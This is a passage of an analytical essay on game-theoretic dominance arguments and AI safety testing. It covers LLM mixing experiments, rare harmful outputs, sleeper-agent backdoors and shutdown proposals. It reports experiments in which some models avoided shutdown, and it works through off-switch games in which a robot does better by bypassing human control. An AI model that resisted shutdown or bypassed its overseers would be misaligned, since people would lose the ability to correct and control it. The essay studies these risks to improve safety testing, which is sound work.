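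Selten's trembles are also independent of each other, whereas a model's later choices can depend on what it has already seen. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. In 63 of 126 sets of choices, the model's next move depended significantly on whether it had won, lost or tied the previous round. The same was true of 36 of 90 people, so neither group behaves like a player with a fixed plan and independent errors.

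Some researchers treat a model's randomness as execution noise. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise four standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Their artificial training games had error rates of zero or 5%, to allow for the randomness of model outputs. They set aside low-confidence classifications for separate analysis. This is a useful precaution, but a model that departs from its plan for a systematic reason may still produce a sequence of moves that resembles one of the four strategies.

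### A token's score is not a payoff

The softmax has the same form as the logit response, with the score in place of the expected payoff and 1/T in place of precision. A sampled model is equivalent to a logit player only if the difference between two actions' scores is proportional to the difference in their expected payoffs. The decoding procedure does not ensure this. Training determines the scores, which can depend on payoffs but also on the wording of the question, the label on an action or its place in a list.

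Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found a large effect of wording in a bluffing game. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number, which may be higher than the true one. Each also sets a threshold and challenges any opposing claim that reaches it. A successful challenge gains 4 points and a mistaken one loses 2. The researchers described the game to two models in three ways that were meant to leave the incentives unchanged, and measured how often the models bluffed when their number was 3 or less:

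| | Story with "claim" and "challenge" | Formal description | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 7.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores vary by a factor of about eight across the three versions, even though the payoffs are the same, so something other than the payoffs affects them. The cause may not be the story itself, because only the first version used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently.

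Pechon-Elkins and Chun also varied the temperature, running ten games of Claude Haiku 4.5 against itself at each setting. It bluffed 57.0% of the time at temperature 0.3, 64.5% at 0.5, 49.5% at 0.7 and 55.4% at 1. These rates show no trend, but the test was too small to rule one out. If each bluff came from a single draw between two tokens, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would multiply the log odds by 3.3 and raise a rate of 55.4% to about 67%. The standard error at temperature 1 is about 5 points, though, so the prediction could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%, a range that includes the observed 57.0%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun call the test underpowered and say that separating the effect of temperature from the model's own preferences would require access to token scores.

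They therefore don't treat the precision they estimate from a language model's choices as a measure of its rationality. In their data, a fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model they tried.

### What models do with a tie

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, provides much better evidence on how models handle indifference. The experiment used a form of matching pennies in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. The payoffs, in multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, are:

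| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

k was 2, 4 or 8. Nobody received any money. Neither player has a weakly dominated strategy, but in the only equilibrium both are indifferent between their actions, just as Row is indifferent between Safe and Exposed when Column never slips. In that equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because this leaves Column indifferent, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Raising Row's prize should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

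Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The open-weight models ran without top-k or top-p truncation, so any token could be sampled. Foster wrote twelve versions of each question, varying the order of the actions and the letters that labelled them. Each open-weight model answered every version 40 times and each commercial model ten times, always in a new conversation. The main results are for temperature 1, with the models reasoning before they answered.

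When k is 2, the game is symmetrical and Row has no reason to prefer either action. A player who broke this tie with small random errors would choose each about half the time. Gemma 4 chose the first action on the list in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Each model appears to mix equally when its replies are averaged over all twelve versions, but only because each action was listed first in half of the versions.

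The same illusion appeared when Gemma 4 had to answer without reasoning. With k at 4 and a base prize of $100, it chose Top every time when Top was listed first and never when Top was listed second. On average it chose Top exactly 50.0% of the time, which matches the equilibrium, but its choices weren't random in any version of the question.

As Row, the models favored Top, the action with the larger possible prize for them, when k was larger. At k = 8, those that reasoned chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 versions in which k was 4 or 8. As Column, most models chose Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4 but hardly changed after that. Nemotron instead chose the first action on the list 95.5% of the time. Increasing the base prize tenfold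 never changed a model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points.

The models' reasoning shows that these choices weren't accidents of sampling. Foster read a random sample of replies from games with k at 4 or 8. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Haiku as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. In some replies as Column, the model chose Right because the equilibrium gives it more weight, and in others it chose Left, breaking the tie in favour of the higher joint earnings.

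That last rule would matter in the Safe/Exposed game. If Column plays Usual, Safe and Exposed both give Row 2, but the players' joint earnings are 4 with Safe and 5 with Exposed. A model that treats Slip as impossible and breaks ties by joint earnings will always choose Exposed, the weakly dominated strategy. A model that breaks ties by listing order will choose Exposed whenever the question mentions it first. A model might also choose Safe because it never gives Row less than Exposed does. Neither action in Foster's game has that advantage, so the experiment can't show how often a model would choose an action for that reason.

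These biases have the same effect as c, the small attraction of Exposed in the earlier calculations. They also undermine the upper limit of one half on the probability of Exposed, which depends on players using better actions more often. If a model always takes the first of two nearly equal options, its average over both orders may stay within this limit even though it chooses Exposed every time Exposed is listed first. Someone who deploys the model normally uses one wording, not a balanced set of twelve.

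Forty identical replies don't prove that the other action is impossible, since an action with a 7% chance in each reply would fail to appear in all forty about one time in twenty. Foster's results rule out random errors as the main way these models break ties, but rare errors may still occur.

### Models that are told to randomise

A model might fail to mix because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't carry out the right ones. To tell these causes apart, Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent or prizes. Foster told them to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time, and tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

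Reasoning made the models' choices more predictable. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 of their replies to prompts with unequal probabilities, where correct randomising would have produced the other letter about 666 times. Nemotron chose the less likely letter far too often when it answered immediately (1,450 times) and far too rarely when it reasoned (46 times). For Qwen3.8, reasoning roughly doubled the average error, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Raising the temperature made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but no temperature brought any of the public models to the stated probabilities.

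A tool that supplied random numbers fixed most of this. The models could ask for a number between 0 and 1 and decide how to use it. The table shows how often they chose the less likely letter:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (3,840 replies) | 0 | 663 | 666 |
| Qwen3.8 (3,840 replies) | 0 | 667 | 666 |
| Nemotron (3,840 replies) | 46 | 667 | 666 |
| Commercial models together (2,880 replies) | 6 | 525 | 499 |

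So the models could follow the instruction when the randomness came from outside. Random sampling during decoding could not replace it, because a model's reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes its final letter.

In the matching game, the tool helped only when the models used it. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision, and its response to its own prize almost disappeared. Gemma 4 drew one 98% of the time when k was 2 but only 7% when k was 4 or 8, and it kept choosing Top. Foster estimates that even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied their choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. For Haiku and Luna, the estimated gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

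When models were shown their own past choices, they departed from randomness in a different way, by tending to balance and alternate their choices. In runs of ten decisions with equal probabilities, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained each letter exactly five times. Independent draws would do this in about 12 of 48 sequences. Five of the six models switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could have predicted the next choice from the last one even though the overall frequencies looked right.

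Foster cites other studies with similar results. In papers including Yang and Zhang's *Failure to Mix* (2025), models asked to sample from a stated distribution return its most likely value. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that models playing matching pennies settle on the same action almost every time. In Alonso Silva's tests of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, models described the equilibrium correctly but didn't follow it.

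Copies of a model share these habits, so their errors are also correlated. In the earlier example, Plan B did worse than Plan A if Row's two opponents slipped independently, but better if they usually slipped together. If both opponents are copies of one model and receive the same question, a wording that leads one to the wrong action will probably mislead the other too, even if their random draws are independent.

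### How often models play weakly dominated actions

In a second-price auction, any bid other than the bidder's true value is weakly dominated. Mammadli and colleagues included this auction among their five games and scored each model's average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest Granite 4.1 model, which they say always bid its true value, came first with 74.3. The largest Granite model, with ten times as many parameters, came last with 69.4. The other eight models scored between 71.4 and 73.8.

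These scores show that a larger model isn't necessarily better at finding a dominant strategy. Because they are averages, they don't show how often each model departed from that strategy. Like the people in the auction experiments, a model could make many wrong bids and lose very little.

The bluffing game gives an actual rate for a different weakly dominated action. In a single round, claiming less than one's number is never better than claiming the number itself. The lower claim wins fewer comparisons. It also attracts fewer challenges, which is a disadvantage because an honest player gains 2 points from a mistaken challenge. The dominance is only weak because a player whose number is 3 gets the same payoff from claiming 1 as from claiming 3 if the opponent claims 6 and never challenges.

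Pechon-Elkins and Chun report that DeepSeek V3 claimed less than its number in 3.2% of its moves, while the other models with usable answers did so in at most 0.5%. The instructions forbade such claims, though the software didn't enforce the rule, so these low rates don't show that the models avoided them because of the payoffs.

Frequent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't belong in this count. The models in the same study cooperated in 89% to 95% of their usable answers, but they played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Cooperating is strictly dominated in a single round, but it can be worthwhile under those conditions if the other player is likely to cooperate in return.

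The same study contains a real execution error, in which the recorded action wasn't the one the model had chosen. Each model could produce at most 1,024 tokens per answer. Two of them, Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, often used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5 instead. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves in the bluffing game and 86% of GPT-5-mini's.

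A claim of 1 is weakly dominated for any player whose number is higher, so the errors made weakly dominated play much more common. In the full record of the bluffing game, 25.9% of moves are claims below the player's number, and nearly all of them come from these errors. The errors always produced a claim of 1 with a threshold of 5, so they gave an opponent a reason to prepare for that action but not for any other.

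## Whether safety analysis can leave out weakly dominated behaviour

Testers looking for dangerous behaviour in AI systems must leave most possible behaviour untested, and weakly dominated behaviour looks sensible to leave out. AI systems act with noise, because language models sample their words, software tools fail and other agents do unexpected things. A capable system can anticipate this, so it has a reason to avoid any strategy that does worse when something goes wrong. Testers can then concentrate on behaviour that benefits the system.

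This view has a good deal in its favour. A system with an incentive to do something harmful may look for a way round each safeguard. For example, a filter that stops 99 in 100 harmful commands stops about 99% of accidental ones, but a system with that incentive can keep rewording its command until one gets through. Some of the earlier evidence also fits this view. Players with logit responses give up the threat to fight in the entry game as their precision rises, and people in the experiments that Velez and Brown reanalysed mostly chose strategies that earned more than the alternatives. Even if the rule is right only nine times in ten, following it may still be the best way for a tester to spend a limited budget.

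### Small losses for the system, large losses for people

Dominance depends on the system's own payoffs, which may have little to do with the harm to others. Suppose a coding agent deletes old files for its users and can check the file path first without reducing its payoff. Skipping the check is weakly dominated, because it makes no difference if the path is right and causes a failure if the path is wrong. Suppose also that the path is wrong once in 10,000 jobs, and that a failure lowers the agent's payoff by 2 units and loses the user data worth $50,000.

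Skipping the check then lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.0002 units per job on average, but users lose an average of $5 per job. Over a million jobs, about 100 users lose their data, and their losses total $5 million. If checking takes effort that lowers the agent's payoff by 0.001 units, skipping is no longer dominated and becomes the agent's better choice. Even if checking takes no effort, an agent that doesn't expect wrong paths may break the tie on irrelevant grounds, as Foster's models did when they picked whichever action was listed first.

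A developer can reduce this problem by making the harm part of the agent's payoff. If a wrong deletion reduced the agent's payoff by 50,000 units, skipping the check would lower its expected payoff by 5 units per job, which would give it a strong reason to check. But the developer has to know about the harm beforehand, and an analyst who has already left the behaviour out of the analysis is less likely to discover it.

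Noise also produces actions that the system doesn't aim for. This hardly matters if harm requires two independent accidents. If an agent forgets the check once in 1,000 jobs and the other accident happens once in 10,000, it deletes the wrong files once in ten million jobs. But some slips are harmful on their own, such as sending a private document to the wrong person. At one slip in 10,000 uses, a million uses produce about 100 such cases, however good the system's intentions are.

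### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester samples 10,000 answers and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − r)^10,000.

This equals 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only higher rates. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 harmful answers in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million samples without a harmful answer.

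Rates in this range do occur. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been through safety training. The requests were plain ones, without any of the tricks that people use to get round such training. The researchers took one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and had another model judge which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

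| | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| **Phi-4** | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| **Olmo-3-7B** | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Nobody has specified these models' payoffs, so the harmful answers aren't weakly dominated in the formal sense. But they show that a model that almost always refuses may still comply often enough to matter at the scale of real use. Greedy decoding would avoid many of these answers but not all, since the most likely tokens sometimes form a harmful answer.

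Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating how often rare events happen. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely from the original. The estimated rate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A tester can get this estimate from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

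On their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also requires full support, meaning the altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original could. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

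Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst request among many that nobody has tested yet. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. The largest such probability, p, tends to grow with the number of requests, n, in a regular way:

−ln(p) = C × n^(−k),

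where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000. The formula then predicts about one in 15,000 for the worst of 10,000 requests and one in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000. A tester can thus see a risk approaching before any harmful answer has appeared.

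Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on other behaviour such as power-seeking. They report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across their tests of worst-case misuse, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are sensitive to which requests happen to be tested, and they rely on real requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests.

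### Situations that training rarely reaches

That last assumption fails if a system behaves differently in situations that rarely arise in tests. Such situations are rare in training too. If one comes up once in a million episodes, ten million training episodes contain about ten chances to correct the system's response, while a billion uses contain about a thousand chances for harm. As with Exposed and Slip, the pressure against a bad response weakens as the situation that exposes it becomes rarer.

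In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the limiting case, a situation that training never reaches. The agent can shut down, which leads to a final state, or go on to other states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. It has learned to pursue rewards that produce the right behaviour in the training situations but could have any values elsewhere.

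If shutting down is optimal under one set of rewards, the final state must be worth more than any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping the final state's reward with that of a revisitable state leaves the agent's behaviour in training unchanged, but makes avoiding shutdown the better choice if the agent cares enough about the future. With nine revisitable states, each set of rewards that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If all of them are equally likely to result from training, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is at most one in ten.

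In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. His example is an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. On that assumption, the agent is as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, even though it has learned what theft is and why it is wrong. Current systems learn such general features and usually apply them to new cases, so training can correct behaviour in situations it never included. This is a good objection to the one-in-ten figure, but it is weaker when a situation differs from the training cases in exactly the feature that determines what the system does.

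In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built systems like that. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the second behaviour. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the result is evidence of how well such behaviour can persist, but not of how often ordinary training creates it.

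A later experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, used models without any planted behaviour. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and continued to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models *how* to comply eliminated the shutdown avoidance.

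Thorstad points out that there was only one task, that it involved no serious harm, and that most of the trouble came from one model. The results suggest that clear instructions correct much of what looks like resistance. They also show why testers can't skip unusual situations. Nobody could have predicted from the models' incentives that the same instruction would almost eliminate the behaviour in two models and leave it common in a third.

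### Threats that an agent can commit to

A situation may also be rare because the agent's own plan prevents it, as the incumbent's plan to fight prevents entry in the entry game. The usual refinements discard this plan, which is weakly dominated. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software that applies these refinements to diagrams showing who makes each decision, what they know at the time and which outcomes they care about. An analyst who models the incumbent's problem in its usual form with this software and asks for subgame-perfect equilibria will therefore get none in which the incumbent plans to fight.

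Suppose the incumbent is a program. Its owner can fix its response in advance and show the code to the entrant, much as the players in Glass's tournament read each other's strategies. Choosing the code is then a move that comes before the entrant's decision. If the program is written to fight, the entrant stays out and the incumbent makes $5 million. Without a commitment, the entrant comes in and the incumbent makes $2 million. Committing to fight isn't weakly dominated in this larger game, and the owner chooses it in the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

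Mistakes by the entrant do little to change this. If the entrant does the opposite of what it intends with probability e, the incumbent's average profits in millions are

with the commitment: 5(1 − e)

without it: 2(1 − e) + 5e.

The commitment is better as long as e is below 37.5%. At one mistake in a thousand, it earns $4.995 million, compared with $2.003 million without it.

In a million encounters, about a thousand entrants come in by accident, and the program starts a price war with every one of them. A human manager who realised that the entry was an accident might let it pass, but the program's fixed code carries out the threat regardless. If the threat were more destructive, these thousand cases could do more harm than all the others together. Noise makes this weakly dominated plan more dangerous but barely reduces the owner's incentive to adopt it.

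The threat needn't be certain, so a model that samples its response and backs down in four tests out of ten could still deter entry. A safety analysis needs to establish whether the agent or its owner can fix the agent's later behaviour in advance, and whether others can verify that the code they saw is the code that is running. If both are possible, the analyst has to add the commitment to the game as a move before applying any refinement.

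### When human error makes waiting the worse choice

So far noise has at least pushed in the direction that the argument for omission expects, if often too weakly. It can also push in the other direction and make a system prefer the less safe option. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind whose value to the human is U, which may be negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, wait and let the human decide, or switch itself off. The payoffs, which the two share, are:

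| | Human would switch it off | Human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | U |
| **Act at once** | U | U |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, and a rational human allows the action only if U isn't negative. Waiting for such a human weakly dominates acting, because it is as good if U is positive and better if U is negative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting has a strictly higher expected value than its other two options. Even a robot that is very confident in its plan then has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

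Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 9, because the human stops the action when it would do harm. But if the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U, waiting is worth

9(1 − e) − 0.5e = 9 − 9.5e.

This falls below 8.5 when e exceeds about 5.3%, and a robot that cares only about the human's interests then does better by bypassing the human.

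The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes. Keeping the values at 10 and −5 but varying the probability of harm gives:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.05% |

If the robot is certain that the action is good, acting gives 10 whatever the human does, while waiting gives 10 or 0, depending on the human's choice. Waiting is now the weakly dominated strategy, and any chance of human error makes it strictly worse than acting. An analyst who assumes that capable systems avoid weakly dominated behaviour must conclude that this robot bypasses human control.

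The dominance changed because waiting looked best only after the human's mistakes had been deleted. In the original game, the human might switch off a robot that was about to do something useful, in which case acting is better than waiting. This is an example of the problem with repeated deletion, where noise brings back possibilities that an earlier step removed.

More severe harm makes waiting much more robust. If a harmful action has a probability of 0.1% but is worth −5,000 instead of −5, waiting is better than acting until the human errs about a third of the time. The kind of error matters too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human to have different error rates for good and harmful actions, and allow the robot to have any belief about U. Let s be the chance that the human stops a good action and m the chance that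 the human allows a harmful one. In the original example, waiting is better if

9s + 0.5m < 0.5.

A robot has much more reason to bypass a supervisor who is too cautious than one who is too lenient. Waiting is at least as good as acting if the human never stops a good action, even if they allow every harmful one. But when the human stops every harmful action, waiting is worse than acting once they also stop more than 5.6% of the good ones.

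Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with a logit response. In the same example, waiting becomes worse when the human wrongly stops 4.6% of good actions and wrongly allows 17.9% of harmful ones. They don't regard every such case as a failure, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers therefore have to decide whose decisions a robot should defer to, and can't simply aim for one that always waits.

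In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, and that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences. In their own version, the human first reports some choices, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another, and the robot estimates the human's tastes from these reports. As in the logit model, the human's choices are noisier when the options are close in value.

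Benavoli and colleagues confirm that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. Noise in the human's behaviour can strengthen or weaken that reason. Unreliable reports leave the robot less sure of what the human wants, which favours waiting for the human's decision, but unreliable decisions at the switch favour acting without waiting. The robot therefore has the least reason to wait when it has learned a great deal about the human's preferences and has observed that the human often presses the wrong button.

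### A safety proposal that relies on dominance

Some researchers would like to make dominance itself into a safeguard. Elliott Thornley proposes a rule of this kind in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), a plan for agents that don't resist being shut down. In one of his examples, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or pay a cost of 1 to block it. Someone will press the button either early or late. The table shows how much the agent achieves in each case:

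| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| **Block** | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average achievement blocks the button, even though for every possible time of shutdown it would achieve more by leaving the button alone. In Thornley's terms, one option *timestep-dominates* another if it gives at least as high an expected total for every possible time of shutdown, and a higher one for some time. His rule is that an agent should never prefer a timestep-dominated option to the one that dominates it, and should always prefer the dominating option. He argues that this rule would always forbid resisting shutdown, because resisting always uses up some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals.

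The argument from mistakes gives an agent no reason to follow this rule. It works only if the probabilities don't depend on the player's choice, but here blocking cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 10%. Early and late shutdown are both possible whatever the agent does, yet blocking still has the higher average payoff. An agent will therefore follow the rule only if its developers succeed in training it to.

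Thorstad criticises a closely related method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, which trains agents to be neutral between shorter and longer lives. He compares it to a bad argument for tax evasion. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will have more money if you didn't pay your taxes, so you shouldn't pay. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collects coins in a small grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many more coins the long one offers. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 1,000, an agent that chose each half the time would collect, on average, about half as many coins as an ordinary agent. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that the evidence for shutdown resistance justifies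 them.

Thornley accepts a similar drawback. Suppose his agent can earn 1 in the first period by working honestly or 2 by stealing, and stealing makes an early shutdown much more likely. Stealing timestep-dominates working, so the agent steals. He replies that any agent that lets itself be shut down must be reckless in this way. Suppose instead that the agent can earn 1 by disabling the shutdown button or 2 by getting on with the job. The numbers are the same, so an agent that looks only at the numbers can't treat the two cases differently. People could also shut the agent down after a theft and retrain it to dislike stealing. This reply is convincing if the first theft does limited damage, but much less so if the theft can't be undone.

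The rule also doesn't always stop an agent from blocking shutdown by accident. An agent that sells lemonade might put its stand on top of the shutdown button because that is the best spot for customers. People can then no longer reach the button, but the agent isn't using any resources to resist shutdown, so no other option need timestep-dominate this one. Thornley mentions this case and hopes that designers can prevent such accidents by setting things up differently.

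The size of the margin also matters. Blocking lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the example, but it might lower a real agent's payoff by only 0.001. An agent that followed the rule with logit noise, at a precision of 5, would then block 49.9% of the time. Thornley proposes training agents with lower rewards for timestep-dominated choices and then testing them on new cases, so developers could make the penalty in training larger than the natural loss. It is uncertain whether what the agents learn would carry over to situations outside training, and a commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* thinks it unlikely.

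Thornley's agents would also lack a preference between earlier and later shutdown, even if one of the two became slightly better. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that such gaps in preference lead agents to play *strictly* dominated strategies, but *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this. While these questions are open, a tester who assumes that an agent never picks dominated options would be assuming what the proposal needs to establish.

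### What deletion can still do for a tester

Dominance is still useful for deciding what to test first. Suppose a tester is comparing two possible behaviours. The first benefits the system. The tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the system does it, in which case it would occur in 1% of uses and cause $100 of harm each time. The second is weakly dominated. The tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the system does it, in which case it would occur once in 100,000 uses but cause $1 million of harm each time. Over a million uses, the expected harm is $200,000 from the first behaviour and $500,000 from the second.

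The first behaviour should still be tested first, because about 300 samples without an occurrence are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples, or 15,000 to 30,000 if importance sampling reduces the number as much as it did for Angell and colleagues. The weakly dominated behaviour moves down the list, but a tester has good reason to keep it there, because it accounts for most of the expected harm as well as most of the testing.

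Deleting weakly dominated strategies can also help predict what a system will *aim* to do, as long as the analyst adds execution errors back before estimating harm. For the coding agent, the analyst would assume that it intends to check the path, then estimate how often it forgets, how often the path is wrong and how much harm a wrong deletion does. If the system's payoffs are uncertain, the analyst should repeat the calculation with a slightly higher payoff for the dominated option and see whether the conclusion changes.

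If a system repeatedly chooses a dominated option in a test, the analyst has probably misjudged its payoffs or its beliefs. Changing the stakes, the wording and the order of the options can help identify the mistake. If the choice depends on the order of the options, the developer can fix the prompt or the training. If the system still chooses the dominated option when the stakes rise, it may be pursuing something the analyst left out of the payoff table.

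A tester can safely ignore a behaviour if the system has no means of carrying it out. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete the wrong ones, whatever its incentives and error rate. The tester only has to check that the permission is missing.
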